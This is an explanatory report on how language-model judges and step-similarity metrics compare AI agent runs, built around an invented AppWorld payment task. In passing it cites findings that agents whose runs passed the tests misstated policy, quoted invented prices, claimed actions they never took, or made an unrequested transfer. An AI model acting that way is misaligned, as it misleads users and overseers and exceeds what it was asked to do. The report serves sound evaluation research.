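# Language-model judges that compare agent runs: recognising the same tactic, and whether the verdict can train an agent

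## Agent runs, language-model judges, and three ways two runs can be the same

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes a command, software executes it and returns the result, and the two steps repeat until the model declares the task finished. The ordered record of messages, commands and results is called a run, or in many papers a "trajectory". Developers often have several runs of one task and want to know whether two of them did the job in the same way. Comparing the text is a poor guide, because two runs can follow the same procedure with hardly any code in common, or differ in one important line when the rest nearly matches. One alternative is to show both runs to a second language model, the judge, and ask whether they did the job in the same way. Papers variously call what the judge should look for a procedure, strategy, approach or workflow, and this report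 uses "tactic" for all of them.

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark that researchers still use in late 2026, simulates nine consumer apps, including email, payments, shopping, music and a phone. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, count 457 endpoints in it. An endpoint is a named function of a service that an agent can call, such as one that lists payments, and each use of an endpoint is a tool call. The agent writes small blocks of Python, and the interpreter keeps variables from one block to the next. When the agent stops, unit tests check that the requested changes happened, that nothing else changed, and that any answer the task asked for is right.

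In *Agent Memory Distillation*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) write a run as $\tau = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T))$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the environment returned. In AppWorld, a step is usually one block of code and its output.

### Why people compare runs

Successful agent runs can be used to train a model by imitation. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTLENS* that public training collections for coding agents commonly keep every run whose final patch passes the tests, and treat them all as equally good examples. They scored 1,136 passing runs from eight models and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working patch through blind retries, repeated breakage or work it never verified. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Someone choosing runs to imitate would want to distinguish these from the sound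 ones, but the test result can't do that because both kinds pass.

A developer who wants an agent to learn several ways of doing a task also has to recognise when a run uses a new one. If changing variable names counts as a new way, the agent gets credit for a cosmetic change.

Many systems also reuse old runs by distilling them into short lessons for later tasks, which must keep the tactic but drop the particulars. Kim and colleagues replace names, passwords and file paths with placeholders. Comparing runs also helps to explain why a lesson failed. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent reliably solved without stored lessons. A judge compared each failed run with a lesson-free run of the same task, found the first turn where they diverged, and classified the cause. It traced 52% of the failures to a lesson that the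 agent had followed.

Auditors, finally, compare what an agent did with what it should have done, whether or not the result came out right.

### One task, three runs

Suppose a user asks, "How much did my roommates pay me last month?" The three runs below are made up but follow AppWorld's conventions. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a variant of the benchmark, instructs the agent to treat any mention of a friend or relation as referring to someone in the phone's contact list, and to get the current date from the phone app. Lists come in pages. A contact search, for example, returns five results per page by default, and the agent can request up to twenty.

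| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the roommates | contact search, filtered by relationship | same | same |
| Reads the payments | endpoint for all transactions | endpoint for received payments only | endpoint for all transactions |
| Stops reading | `while` loop, ends at an empty page | `for` loop, counts up to the number of pages that the service reports | after the first page |
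| Keeps | incoming, from a roommate, last month | from a roommate, last month | incoming, from a roommate, last month |
| Combines | sum | sum, under other variable names | sum |

Run C is A's code without the paging loop. Real agents also stop after the first page. Lee and colleagues describe a run that was asked to add all of a user's friends on a payment app. It searched the contacts once, at the default page size, so it found only five of the six friends and never added the last. Kim and colleagues show two runs that totalled payment requests, one getting $833 and the other $341. The second run read only the first page, but it also called the endpoint for sent requests instead of received ones. The missing pages therefore explain only part of that gap, whereas the invented runs A and C differ only in paging.

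### Outcome, steps, tactic

Two runs have *outcome equivalence* when they reach the same task-relevant result. Whether they do depends on the data they encounter. One account has four transactions, all on one page: roommates paid the user $40 and $25 last month, a roommate paid $30 the month before, and the user paid a shop. A, B and C all answer $65. A second account has twelve transactions on three pages, with the same $40 and $25 on page one and further payments from last month of $30 on page two and $15 on page three. For this account, A and B answer $110, but C still answers $65.

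The result includes side effects as well as the answer. In one failure that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the user wanted to send someone $250, and the agent first topped up the payment account from a newly added card. The run failed the test because nobody had asked for that transfer.

*Step-level similarity* measures how far the actions of two runs coincide, either one by one or as sets. By nearly any such measure, A is closer to C than to B, because B calls a different endpoint and uses a different loop. Two runs can score high and still differ in an important way. *RefCon* (2026) shows two AppWorld runs that are identical for eleven steps and differ slightly at the twelfth, yet one ends with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Counting calls instead of comparing code can also mislead. On the four-transaction account, A requests a second page and gets an empty list, whereas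 B learns from the first reply that there is only one page and stops. A therefore makes two payment requests while B and C make one each, so the count wrongly groups B with C.

*Tactic-level equivalence* is the judgement that two runs implement the same procedural logic, whatever names and code they use. That logic consists of what a run obtains, the order its steps must follow, the checks it applies, and how it combines the results. A and B both identify the roommates from the contact list, read payments until a check confirms that none are left, filter the payments, and add them up. C lacks that check, so its tactic differs from A's for both accounts, including the one where their answers agree.

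| Pair | Outcome, 4 transactions | Outcome, 12 transactions | Step-level similarity | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | same | lower | same |
| A and C | same | different | high | different |

Where an agent gets a fact is also part of its tactic. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a task similar to the roommate task as an example in the prompt for a model that reviews runs. In the example, an agent guesses who the roommates are from words like "rent" in the payment descriptions and gets a total of 79 instead of 1,068. A run that guessed this way could page through every record and still not share A's tactic.

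### Why a correct result does not settle the matter

The difference between A and C has no practical effect on one small account, where both give the same answer, but it matters to anyone who imitates, rewards or reuses C, because they will meet larger accounts. There is also evidence that runs with correct results often involve faulty conduct.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured this with a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop under a written company policy. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all models from the second half of 2025, attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, checking whether the agent acted according to the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data faithfully,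 respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful run still counted as a success only if it passed all six checks.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark had reported no longer counted after the six checks. GPT-5 lost the smallest share, and Mistral lost the largest, in the airline tasks. The checks also changed the models' ranking. In the shop tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 68% to 61% on outcomes but trailed by 16% to 27% after the checks.

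Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline-task successes that the language-model judge had flagged as suspect, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms there, but it may have missed some violations, in which case the true share is higher. More importantly, "procedure" in their paper is broader than "tactic". They contrast a trajectory, which is the bare log of events, with a procedure, which includes policies and everything the agent told the customer. An agent that quotes an invented price violates the procedure, though its tactic may be the same as an honest run's. So the 27–78% is not an estimate of how often two successful runs differ in tactic, but it does show that a test of the final state can pass many runs that a reader would reject.

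### What a judge returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines judging as $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$. A language model receives the material $x$ combined with a context $C$, usually a prompt that sets out the criteria, and generates an evaluation $\mathcal{E}$. Here $x$ is one run or a pair of runs, and $\mathcal{E}$ can take several forms.

The simplest verdict is a yes or no. "Do these runs use the same tactic?" should get a yes for A and B and a no for A and C. A yes for A and C is a *false match*, and a no for A and B is a *false split*. A choice asks the judge to pick from a list, for example which of B and C follows A's tactic, or which of two runs is better, often with the option of a tie. A scalar rating scores a run or a pair with a single number, such as from 1 to 10. A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong in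 a run. For C, "The run never requests page two" would be a good critique.

These forms differ in how much a reader can check. The critique of C includes a fact that anyone can check in the run. A rating of 8 for the pair A and C might mean that the judge treated the missing loop as minor or that it failed to detect that the loop was missing.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a judge's verdicts are any good, researchers compare them with human labels. The share of cases on which the two agree is easy to compute and flatters the judge when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

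$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Say a person and a judge each label 100 pairs of runs:

| | Judge: same tactic | Judge: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: same tactic | 70 | 10 | 80 |
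| Person: different | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so $P_o = 0.80$. Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. With 40 agreements on each label and 10 errors each way, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. Of the 20 pairs that really differ, the judge passed 10 as the same, a false-match rate of one half. This rate is the number to look at if runs like C are a concern, and neither raw agreement nor kappa shows it.

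In practice, raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, which implies that about 71% agreement would be expected by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with a smaller gap, where raw agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59.

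Some papers report kappa between two judges instead of between a judge and a person. Lee and colleagues had two models label how an agent used records of its past runs. Kappa was 0.77 for why the agent had opened the records, 0.63 for what it was looking for and 0.46 for what effect the reading had. These figures measure how consistent the judges are with each other, so they can be high even when both judges make the same mistake, such as overlooking missing loops.

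### From verdicts to training

Comparison becomes more consequential once its results feed into training. In reinforcement learning the model under training, called the policy, attempts a task several times and receives a reward for each run. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then asks how each run did relative to the others. *R³L* (2026) writes the group-relative advantage for whole agent runs as

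$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

Suppose A, B and C are grouped with a fourth run that did not filter by month, and only a correct answer is rewarded. On the four-transaction account, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for the fourth run, so training strengthens C's single-page reading and A's loop equally. On the twelve-transaction account, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1 for A and B and −1 for C and the fourth run.

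If all four runs earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *PearlVLA* (2026), a robotics paper, states this for its version of the formula. Chen and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean of the *other* runs' rewards from each reward and skips the division by the standard deviation, which worked better in their AppWorld experiments. On the small account, this variant gives +0.33 for A, B and C and −1 for the fourth run, so C still gets the same value as A.

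A judge can change this by changing $R$. Suppose a run earns one extra point when the judge finds that it uses the same tactic as a trusted run like A. With correct verdicts, the rewards on the small account are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and C's advantage falls from +0.58 to −0.30. If the judge wrongly decides that C also uses that tactic, the rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and C's advantage returns to +0.58, its value without the judge.

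## Measuring similarity step by step

A developer can compare two runs without a judge by treating each run as a list of steps and using ordinary code to measure how closely the lists match. Agent toolkits include such measures, and papers from late 2026 still rely on them.

The roommate runs show how they behave. Write *s* for the contact search, *t* for one request to the endpoint for all transactions, *r* for one request to the endpoint for received payments, and *c* for the code that filters and adds. On the twelve-transaction account, where the payments fill three pages, the runs become:

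- A: s, t, t, t, c
- B: s, r, r, r, c
- C: s, t, c

For simplicity, this leaves out A's last request, which returns an empty page and ends the loop.

### Matching against a reference run

The strictest measures test whether a run reproduces a reference run that the developer has chosen. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has three such tests, which ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines. An exact match allows no extra, missing or reordered calls. An in-order match requires every call in the reference, in the same order, but allows other calls in between. An any-order match drops the condition on order. For a run $X$ and a reference $R$:

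$$\text{exact: } X = R \qquad \text{in-order: } R \text{ is a subsequence of } X \qquad \text{any-order: } R \subseteq X$$

Each test returns 1 or 0. If A is the reference and repeated calls count separately, B and C both fail all three tests, so the tests don't distinguish the run that uses A's tactic from the run that doesn't. If C is the reference, A passes the in-order and any-order tests because they allow extra calls, while B fails.

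LangChain, another agent toolkit, adds a subset test, which passes a run if all its calls appear in the reference. The test is meant to catch unnecessary calls. With A as the reference, C passes and B fails.

By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if both their names and arguments match. In an example from Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the reference run switches off device 2, but the agent's run calls the same function on device 3. Comparing only the names would treat these calls as equal.

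Google Cloud also gives partial credit, through precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{actions in } X \text{ that also appear in } R}{\text{all actions in } X} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{actions in } R \text{ that also appear in } X}{\text{all actions in } R}$$

If A is again the reference and each page request counts as a separate action, C has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60, and B has 0.40 for both.

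### Edit distance and overlap

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, needs no reference and works for any two runs. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{edit}}(X, Y) = 1 - \frac{d(X, Y)}{\max(|X|, |Y|)}$$

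Turning A into B takes three substitutions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40. Turning A into C takes two deletions, which gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages this similarity over all pairs of runs of the same task to measure how consistently an agent behaves.

Jaccard overlap compares the sets of actions that two runs use, regardless of order and repetition:

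$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|S_X \cap S_Y|}{|S_X \cup S_Y|}$$

A and B share two of their four distinct actions, *s* and *c*, so their similarity is 0.50. A and C use the same three actions, so theirs is 1.00.

Using sets of adjacent pairs of actions instead of single actions recovers some of the information about order. A's pairs are *st*, *tt* and *tc*. C has two of these, while B has none, because its pairs are *sr*, *rr* and *rc*. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure along with edit distance, the frequencies of action types, and whether two runs begin with the same action.

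Another common measure uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that occurs in both runs in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this subsequence has length $L$, the similarity is $2L/(|X| + |Y|)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), also common, compares how often each action occurs in the two runs. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for runs with no action in common.

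| Measure | A and B (same tactic) | A and C (different tactic) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard, single actions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard, adjacent pairs | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Action frequencies (1 − JSD) | 0.40 | 0.95 |

All five measures put A closer to the wrong run. Small changes to how actions are counted don't fix this. With A's empty last request included, the edit similarities are 0.33 and 0.50. If requests for different pages count as different actions, the Jaccard scores for single actions fall to 0.25 and 0.60.

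The result also depends on how much counts as one step. An AppWorld agent can put its whole paging loop into one block of code. If each block gets one letter, runs A and C both become s, t, c and look identical.

Edit similarity also depends heavily on length. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows two coding agents that fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps and the other in 49, with repeated failures along the way. Turning one run into the other takes at least 39 insertions or deletions, so their similarity cannot exceed 10/49, or about 0.20, even if the longer run contains every step of the shorter one.

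### Aligning typed actions

One remedy is to replace raw commands with broader types before comparing. Shu and colleagues' TraceProbe framework does this for coding agents, using fixed rules to sort every action into one of nine types: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, starting a sub-agent, planning, navigating, fetching and reasoning. The rules also give each action a target, such as a file path or a search query, and a label for its effect. For example, a file write is labelled "survived" if it lasted to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write replaced it.

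TraceProbe then aligns two runs by their longest common subsequence, which takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. Two actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. File actions must have the same path within the repository, while TraceProbe compares commands and searches by their normalised intent or scope. Two successful actions can match even if their effect labels differ, but a failed action matches only another failed one. The blocks of steps left unmatched or out of order show where the runs diverge. TraceProbe uses these blocks to rate agreement with the reference as strong, moderate or weak in three areas: which files the run worked on, how stable its edits were, and how it finished.

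Shu and colleagues applied this to 2,500 runs on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They held the model fixed and compared scaffolds, the programs through which a model acts. With GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenCode had moderate or weak agreement on files in 93.0% of comparisons. With Opus 4.6, the figure for Claude Code and OpenCode was 18.6%.

They also tested how much the choice of reference matters by replacing the Codex run with the shortest successful run of the same task. This changed the rating for files in 0.69% of cases, for how the run finished in 8.7%, and for edit stability in 22.1%. Weak agreement means only that a run departed from the reference, not that its quality was low.

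Grouping actions into types can fix the roommate example, at least on the larger account. If *t* and *r* share the label *p*, for "read payments", A and B both become s, p, p, p, c. Their edit similarity is then 1.00, while C stays at 0.60. Jaccard overlap still can't distinguish the runs, because all three now use the same set of actions.

On the four-transaction account, however, the new labels don't help edit similarity either. A makes two payment requests and B and C make one each, so A becomes s, p, p, c, and the other two become s, p, c. B now matches C perfectly and A only at 0.75. The check that sets B apart from C is in B's code, and on this account it doesn't show up in the list of calls. The same problem arises whether a person writes the list of types or a program learns it from past runs.

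### Asking a model whether two actions match

Fixed types require someone to decide in advance which actions count as the same. A language model can decide case by case instead. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) uses this approach for agents that operate websites. The model reads one action by a person and one by an agent, and is instructed to answer 1 if both express the same intent and 0 otherwise. "Search for flights" and "find flights" match, as do actions that differ only in capitalization or spacing, but actions with different dates don't.

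For reference runs, the two authors completed 794 of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark by hand and recorded each step. They then gave a model the human run and the agent's run and had it list the steps that matched. The resulting score is the average share of human steps that the agent also performed:

$$\text{step success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{human steps matched in task } i}{\text{human steps in task } i}$$

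An agent that chose one action at a time scored 0.82 on step success, and one that wrote a full plan first scored 0.58. Their task success rates were much closer, at 38.41% and 36.29%. Even on tasks that the agents completed successfully, their step success scores were 0.89 and 0.63. The score reflects a difference that task outcomes don't, but one example shows that this difference need not be in the tactic.

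The task in that example is to find the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan Airport. The human run has eight steps, and the planning agent's plan appears to match six of them, which would give a score of 0.75. One of the missing steps selects travel on foot, without which the walking time may be wrong. The other clicks "Reverse Directions" to move Harvard into the starting field, which the plan does by typing "Harvard University" there instead. Each missing step lowers the score by 0.125, although only the first could change the answer.

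The printed human run never switches back from walking to driving, so an agent that did would get no credit for the switch.

Other methods define a match differently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and treats two actions as equivalent if each follows from the other. *RealGUINoise* (2026), which compares an agent's runs on clean and cluttered interfaces, computes an edit distance in which steps match if they start from the same task-relevant state, have the same effect, and lead to equivalent states. That rule depends on what an action does rather than its name, so it could plausibly match B's payment requests to A's. But a rule for matching single steps can't check anything that spans several steps, such as whether the run kept reading until no pages were left.

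### Runs that followed the same runbook

The roommate runs are invented, so they show that step measures can fail but not how often they do. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, report a small test on real runs. Their method turns a successful run into a runbook, a guide that lists the required end state, the main milestones, useful checks, ways to recover from errors, and common pitfalls. The runbook may describe the task's interfaces but must not contain the finished answer. The same model, Qwen-3.8-27B, then solves the task again from the start, using the runbook.

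For each of two tasks, Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs that followed the same runbook with pairs that followed different runbooks. One task involved parsing Markdown text, with twelve runs from three runbooks. The other involved reconstructing output from the fluid-simulation package OpenFOAM, with eight runs from two runbooks. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Markdown, same runbook | Markdown, different | OpenFOAM, same runbook | OpenFOAM, different |
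|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs | 18 | 48 | 12 | 16 |
| Exact commands (Jaccard) | 19.1 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Command order (longest common subsequence) | 24.6 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Programs used (Jaccard) | 66.9 | 52.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Adjacent pairs of programs (Jaccard) | 34.0 | 18.9 | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Action types in sequence (edit similarity) | 53.6 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| Exact commands without the first two turns | 12.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

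On the Markdown task, runs with the same runbook were more alike on every measure than runs with different runbooks. On OpenFOAM, runs with the same runbook shared slightly more exact commands, but their sequences of action types were slightly less alike. The OpenFOAM figures come from only eight runs, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. Still, comparing action types did not identify the runs that shared a runbook.

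The low absolute overlap may matter more. Two runs that followed the same runbook shared on average only 19.1% of their distinct commands on one task and 12.6% on the other. Anyone who required a high overlap to call two procedures the same would have counted nearly all of these pairs as different.

The test is an imperfect stand-in for a comparison of tactics. A runbook fixes goals, milestones and checks but leaves the commands, the tools and much of the order to the agent, so two runs with the same runbook may differ in tactic. Runs with different runbooks may also share a tactic, because the different runbooks for a task seem to come from a single successful run and may describe much the same procedure. A runbook doesn't ensure success either, as 7 of the 12 Markdown runs and 7 of the 8 OpenFOAM runs passed. Li and colleagues note that their scores measure the structure of execution and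 not equivalence of meaning.

### Where step measures work well

Step measures can still do as well as a judge for some purposes. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran five models on four sets of tool-use tasks and tried to predict whether a run had succeeded from how well it agreed with three other runs of the same task. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. Action-based measures averaged 0.705, and a judge that decided whether two runs reached the same outcome averaged 0.686. The comparison somewhat favours the action-based measures, because their average uses the best of four measures for each combination of model and task set. Bouchard and Chauhan also warn that these measures ignore the arguments of calls and may penalise valid alternatives.

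Once the runs exist, step measures need no further model calls, but this may save little money even in a large comparison. Fujikawa and colleagues compared 100 models on 50 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Comparing every pair of models on every task means 247,500 pairs of runs. Bouchard and Chauhan put their judge at $0.002 per task for three comparisons, and at that price all 247,500 would cost about $165.

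Repeatability is a better reason to use step-by-step measures. The same two runs always get the same score, and anyone can trace a difference to particular steps and a written rule. Shu and colleagues kept labels from a language model out of their main results because a new model or prompt might change the labels.

Step measures also suit tasks with a prescribed order, such as LangChain's example of an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises an action. ADK recommends its matching tests for checking such workflows and for confirming that an update has not changed which tools an agent calls. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying sequences of actions make it harder to audit an agent for compliance, though they would drop the measure for open-ended creative work. If a company's rules require the endpoint for all transactions, an exact-match test correctly rejects B, even though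 B implements A's tactic and gets the right total.

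## When a different endpoint, loop or variable changes the procedure

Runs A and B use different endpoints, loops and variable names, but they implement the same tactic. That verdict depends on facts about each difference, and would be wrong if, for example, the endpoint for received payments left out some incoming payments. The same kind of change can be harmless in one place and alter the procedure in another, so a judge needs a criterion for each kind.

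### Names

Consistent renaming is harmless. If a run calls its list of roommates `rm` instead of `roommates` throughout, nothing else changes. What matters is the thing a name refers to. Here are two ways to start the roommate task:

```python
people = search_contacts(relationship="roommate")
people = search_contacts()
```

Even if all the code after the second line matches run A's exactly, the run will still count payments from friends and relatives who live elsewhere. A judge has to trace each variable back to its assignment, which in AppWorld may be many code blocks earlier.

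Function names can mislead in the same way. Ugare and Chandra (2026) give a real example in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. Two patches to the web framework Django were meant to print early years with two digits. One calls `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the other pads `year % 100` to two digits. The first patch crashes because the patched file defines its own `format`, which takes a date. With Python's built-in `format`, both patches would turn 476 into "76", and a model that reasoned without a set structure judged them equivalent.

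### Loops

A `while` loop, a `for` loop, a recursive function (one that calls itself) and a single batch request are interchangeable if they visit the same items, stop under the same condition and have the same side effects. Run A's loop might look like this:

```python
page = 0
while True:
    batch = list_transactions(page=page)
    if not batch:
        break
    payments += batch
    page += 1
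```

Suppose the service returns five transactions per page. Adding the test `if len(batch) < 5: break` just after `payments += batch` is harmless and often saves a request, because a short page must be the last one. Adding the same test just before that line makes the run discard the last page whenever it isn't full. On the twelve-transaction account, the answer drops from $110 to $95.

Splitting a loop can be harmless too. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) counts two programs as "essentially the same" if one does two unrelated jobs in a single loop and the other does each in its own loop. Side effects need more care, because a batch request to send five reminders may send none if one address is invalid, whereas a loop that sends them one at a time may send three before reaching that address.

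The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the run. Asking for twenty transactions per page instead of five makes no difference to run A, which reads every page anyway. But the same change would let run C see all twelve transactions and answer $110. A judge therefore needs more than a fixed list of harmless edits.

### Endpoints

One endpoint can replace another if it returns the data that the task needs with the same coverage, freshness, permissions and effects.

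The endpoints have to match only in the data that the run uses. B's endpoint omits outgoing payments, but A discards those anyway, so the replacement is harmless. Calling the endpoint for received payment *requests*, which has nearly the same name, would change the procedure because it lists what other people have asked the user to pay.

The other conditions work similarly. If the service compiles its statement overnight, the statement is recent enough for last month's payments but not for today's. Reading the payments from the roommates' own accounts might give the right total, but the roommates never granted that access. An endpoint that lists payment notifications may also mark them as read, which changes the user's account even if the user only asked for a number.

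The judge often can't settle these points from an endpoint's name, so it needs the documentation as well as the runs. Ugare and Chandra examined the errors of their most accurate setup and found that the model sometimes guessed what a library function did from its name because it had no access to the source code.

### Order, guards and recovery

Two steps can swap places if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. If step $i$ reads the data $R_i$ and changes the data $W_i$, the condition is:

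$$W_1 \cap R_2 = R_1 \cap W_2 = W_1 \cap W_2 = \varnothing$$

Run A could read the payments before it looks up the roommates, since both steps only read data. But if a user wants to save the songs in a music queue as a playlist and then clear the queue, an agent that clears the queue before saving it will create an empty playlist.

A guard is a check before an action that is hard to reverse. An agent can write "send the $250 if the balance is at least $250" or "stop if the balance is below $250, otherwise send the money", and the guard is the same. The following code has no guard:

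```python
balance = get_balance()
send_money(250)
if balance < 250:
    print("Balance too low")
```

When the balance is high enough, this code makes the same calls in the same order as the guarded version and gets the same result, so the missing guard can't be detected from that run. C's missing loop is just as hard to detect when the account has only one page.

An agent can apply a guard outside its code. It may print the balance in one block, read it, and send the money in the next. The printed balance shows that the agent had the information, but not that it would have stopped if the balance were too low. A cautious judge would count this as a guard only if the run shows that the decision depended on the balance, for example in a message that compares it with the amount to be sent.

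In error recovery, what matters most is what the failed attempt may already have done. Repeating a read after a timeout is harmless, whether the agent retries at once or waits a minute. Retrying a payment can pay someone twice, because the first request may have gone through before the connection failed. A run that checks the transaction list for the payment before retrying uses a different tactic from one that simply retries. A judge can usually ignore failed calls that changed nothing, such as a request the service rejected for a misspelt parameter.

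### Did run C use A's tactic badly, or a different one?

Run C fails the criterion for loops because it reads one page of payments and stops, whereas A would read the other pages too. C's agent may have intended to use A's tactic and forgotten about those pages. In that case, C is A's tactic with a bug if sameness means having the same intent, but a different tactic if it means behaving the same way.

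Behaviour is the right standard for anyone who will imitate, reward or reuse the run itself. An auditor also needs to know which records the agent actually read, even if it meant to read others.

Comparing runs by intent is more useful for working out what went wrong, because it traces the failure to one missing loop, not to the plan. It is also better for counting how many ways an agent knows to do a task. Comparing by behaviour would count every new bug as a new way, so an agent could earn credit for variety by making mistakes.

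Intent is harder to establish, though. Reading only one page was a mistake if C's agent had written "I'll fetch all the transactions", but a choice if it had written "One page should be enough for last month". In the second case, C's tactic differs from A's by either standard. Many runs contain no such sentence, and an agent's account of its plan may not match what it did. A judge can preserve more information by reporting separately whether two runs follow the same plan and whether each run carried it out.

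### How much detail counts

The verdict also depends on how much detail one uses to describe the runs. The table below tests four descriptions of run A against B, C and the run that guesses the roommates from payment descriptions.

| Description of run A | B | C | Guessing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up what the roommates paid last month | fits | fits | fits |
| Finds the roommates in the contact list, reads payments, filters and adds | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
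| The same, but keeps reading until no payments are left | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| The same, using the endpoint for all transactions | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

The third description is at the level of a tactic. But a judge that has to decide only whether two runs take "the same approach" could reasonably use the level of detail in any row, so the developer must specify which one to use.

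Computer scientists have the same difficulty with algorithms. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places every possible definition of sameness between two extremes, one in which no two programs are the same and one in which all programs that compute the same function are the same.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures the everyday notion of two algorithms being the same. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, and the answer is 6 because it divides 12. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger instead, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally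 6 and 6.

The two versions could be called different because the subtraction version is slower and a child who can't divide yet can follow it. But most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", and on a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, they can even become the same program. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two versions count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose. A difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not a large computer, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method cares mostly about the underlying idea.

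They also show how small changes can add up to a different algorithm. Quicksort sorts a list by splitting it around a chosen element, which in one variant is the median of three elements. Using the median of five hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does going from five to seven. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the median is about as hard as sorting the list.

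Agent runs can also form such chains. Suppose A stops after 1,000 pages as a precaution. Lowering the limit to 999 makes no meaningful difference, yet 999 such reductions turn A into C. If a judge labels each neighbouring pair as the same tactic, linking its verdicts would put A and C in one group.

### The exact version of the problem

One part of the problem has an exact form. Two programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input:

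$$P \equiv Q \iff P(x) = Q(x) \text{ for all } x$$

For agent runs, $P$ and $Q$ are the code that the agents wrote, and $x$ is the user's account. Program equivalence then means outcome equivalence on every possible account, not just the one the runs encountered. If behaviour is the standard, two runs with the same tactic should pass this test. A and C fail it because their outcomes differ on the twelve-transaction account. But passing does not guarantee that two runs used the same tactic. Quicksort and mergesort both sort any list correctly, but few people would call them the same algorithm.

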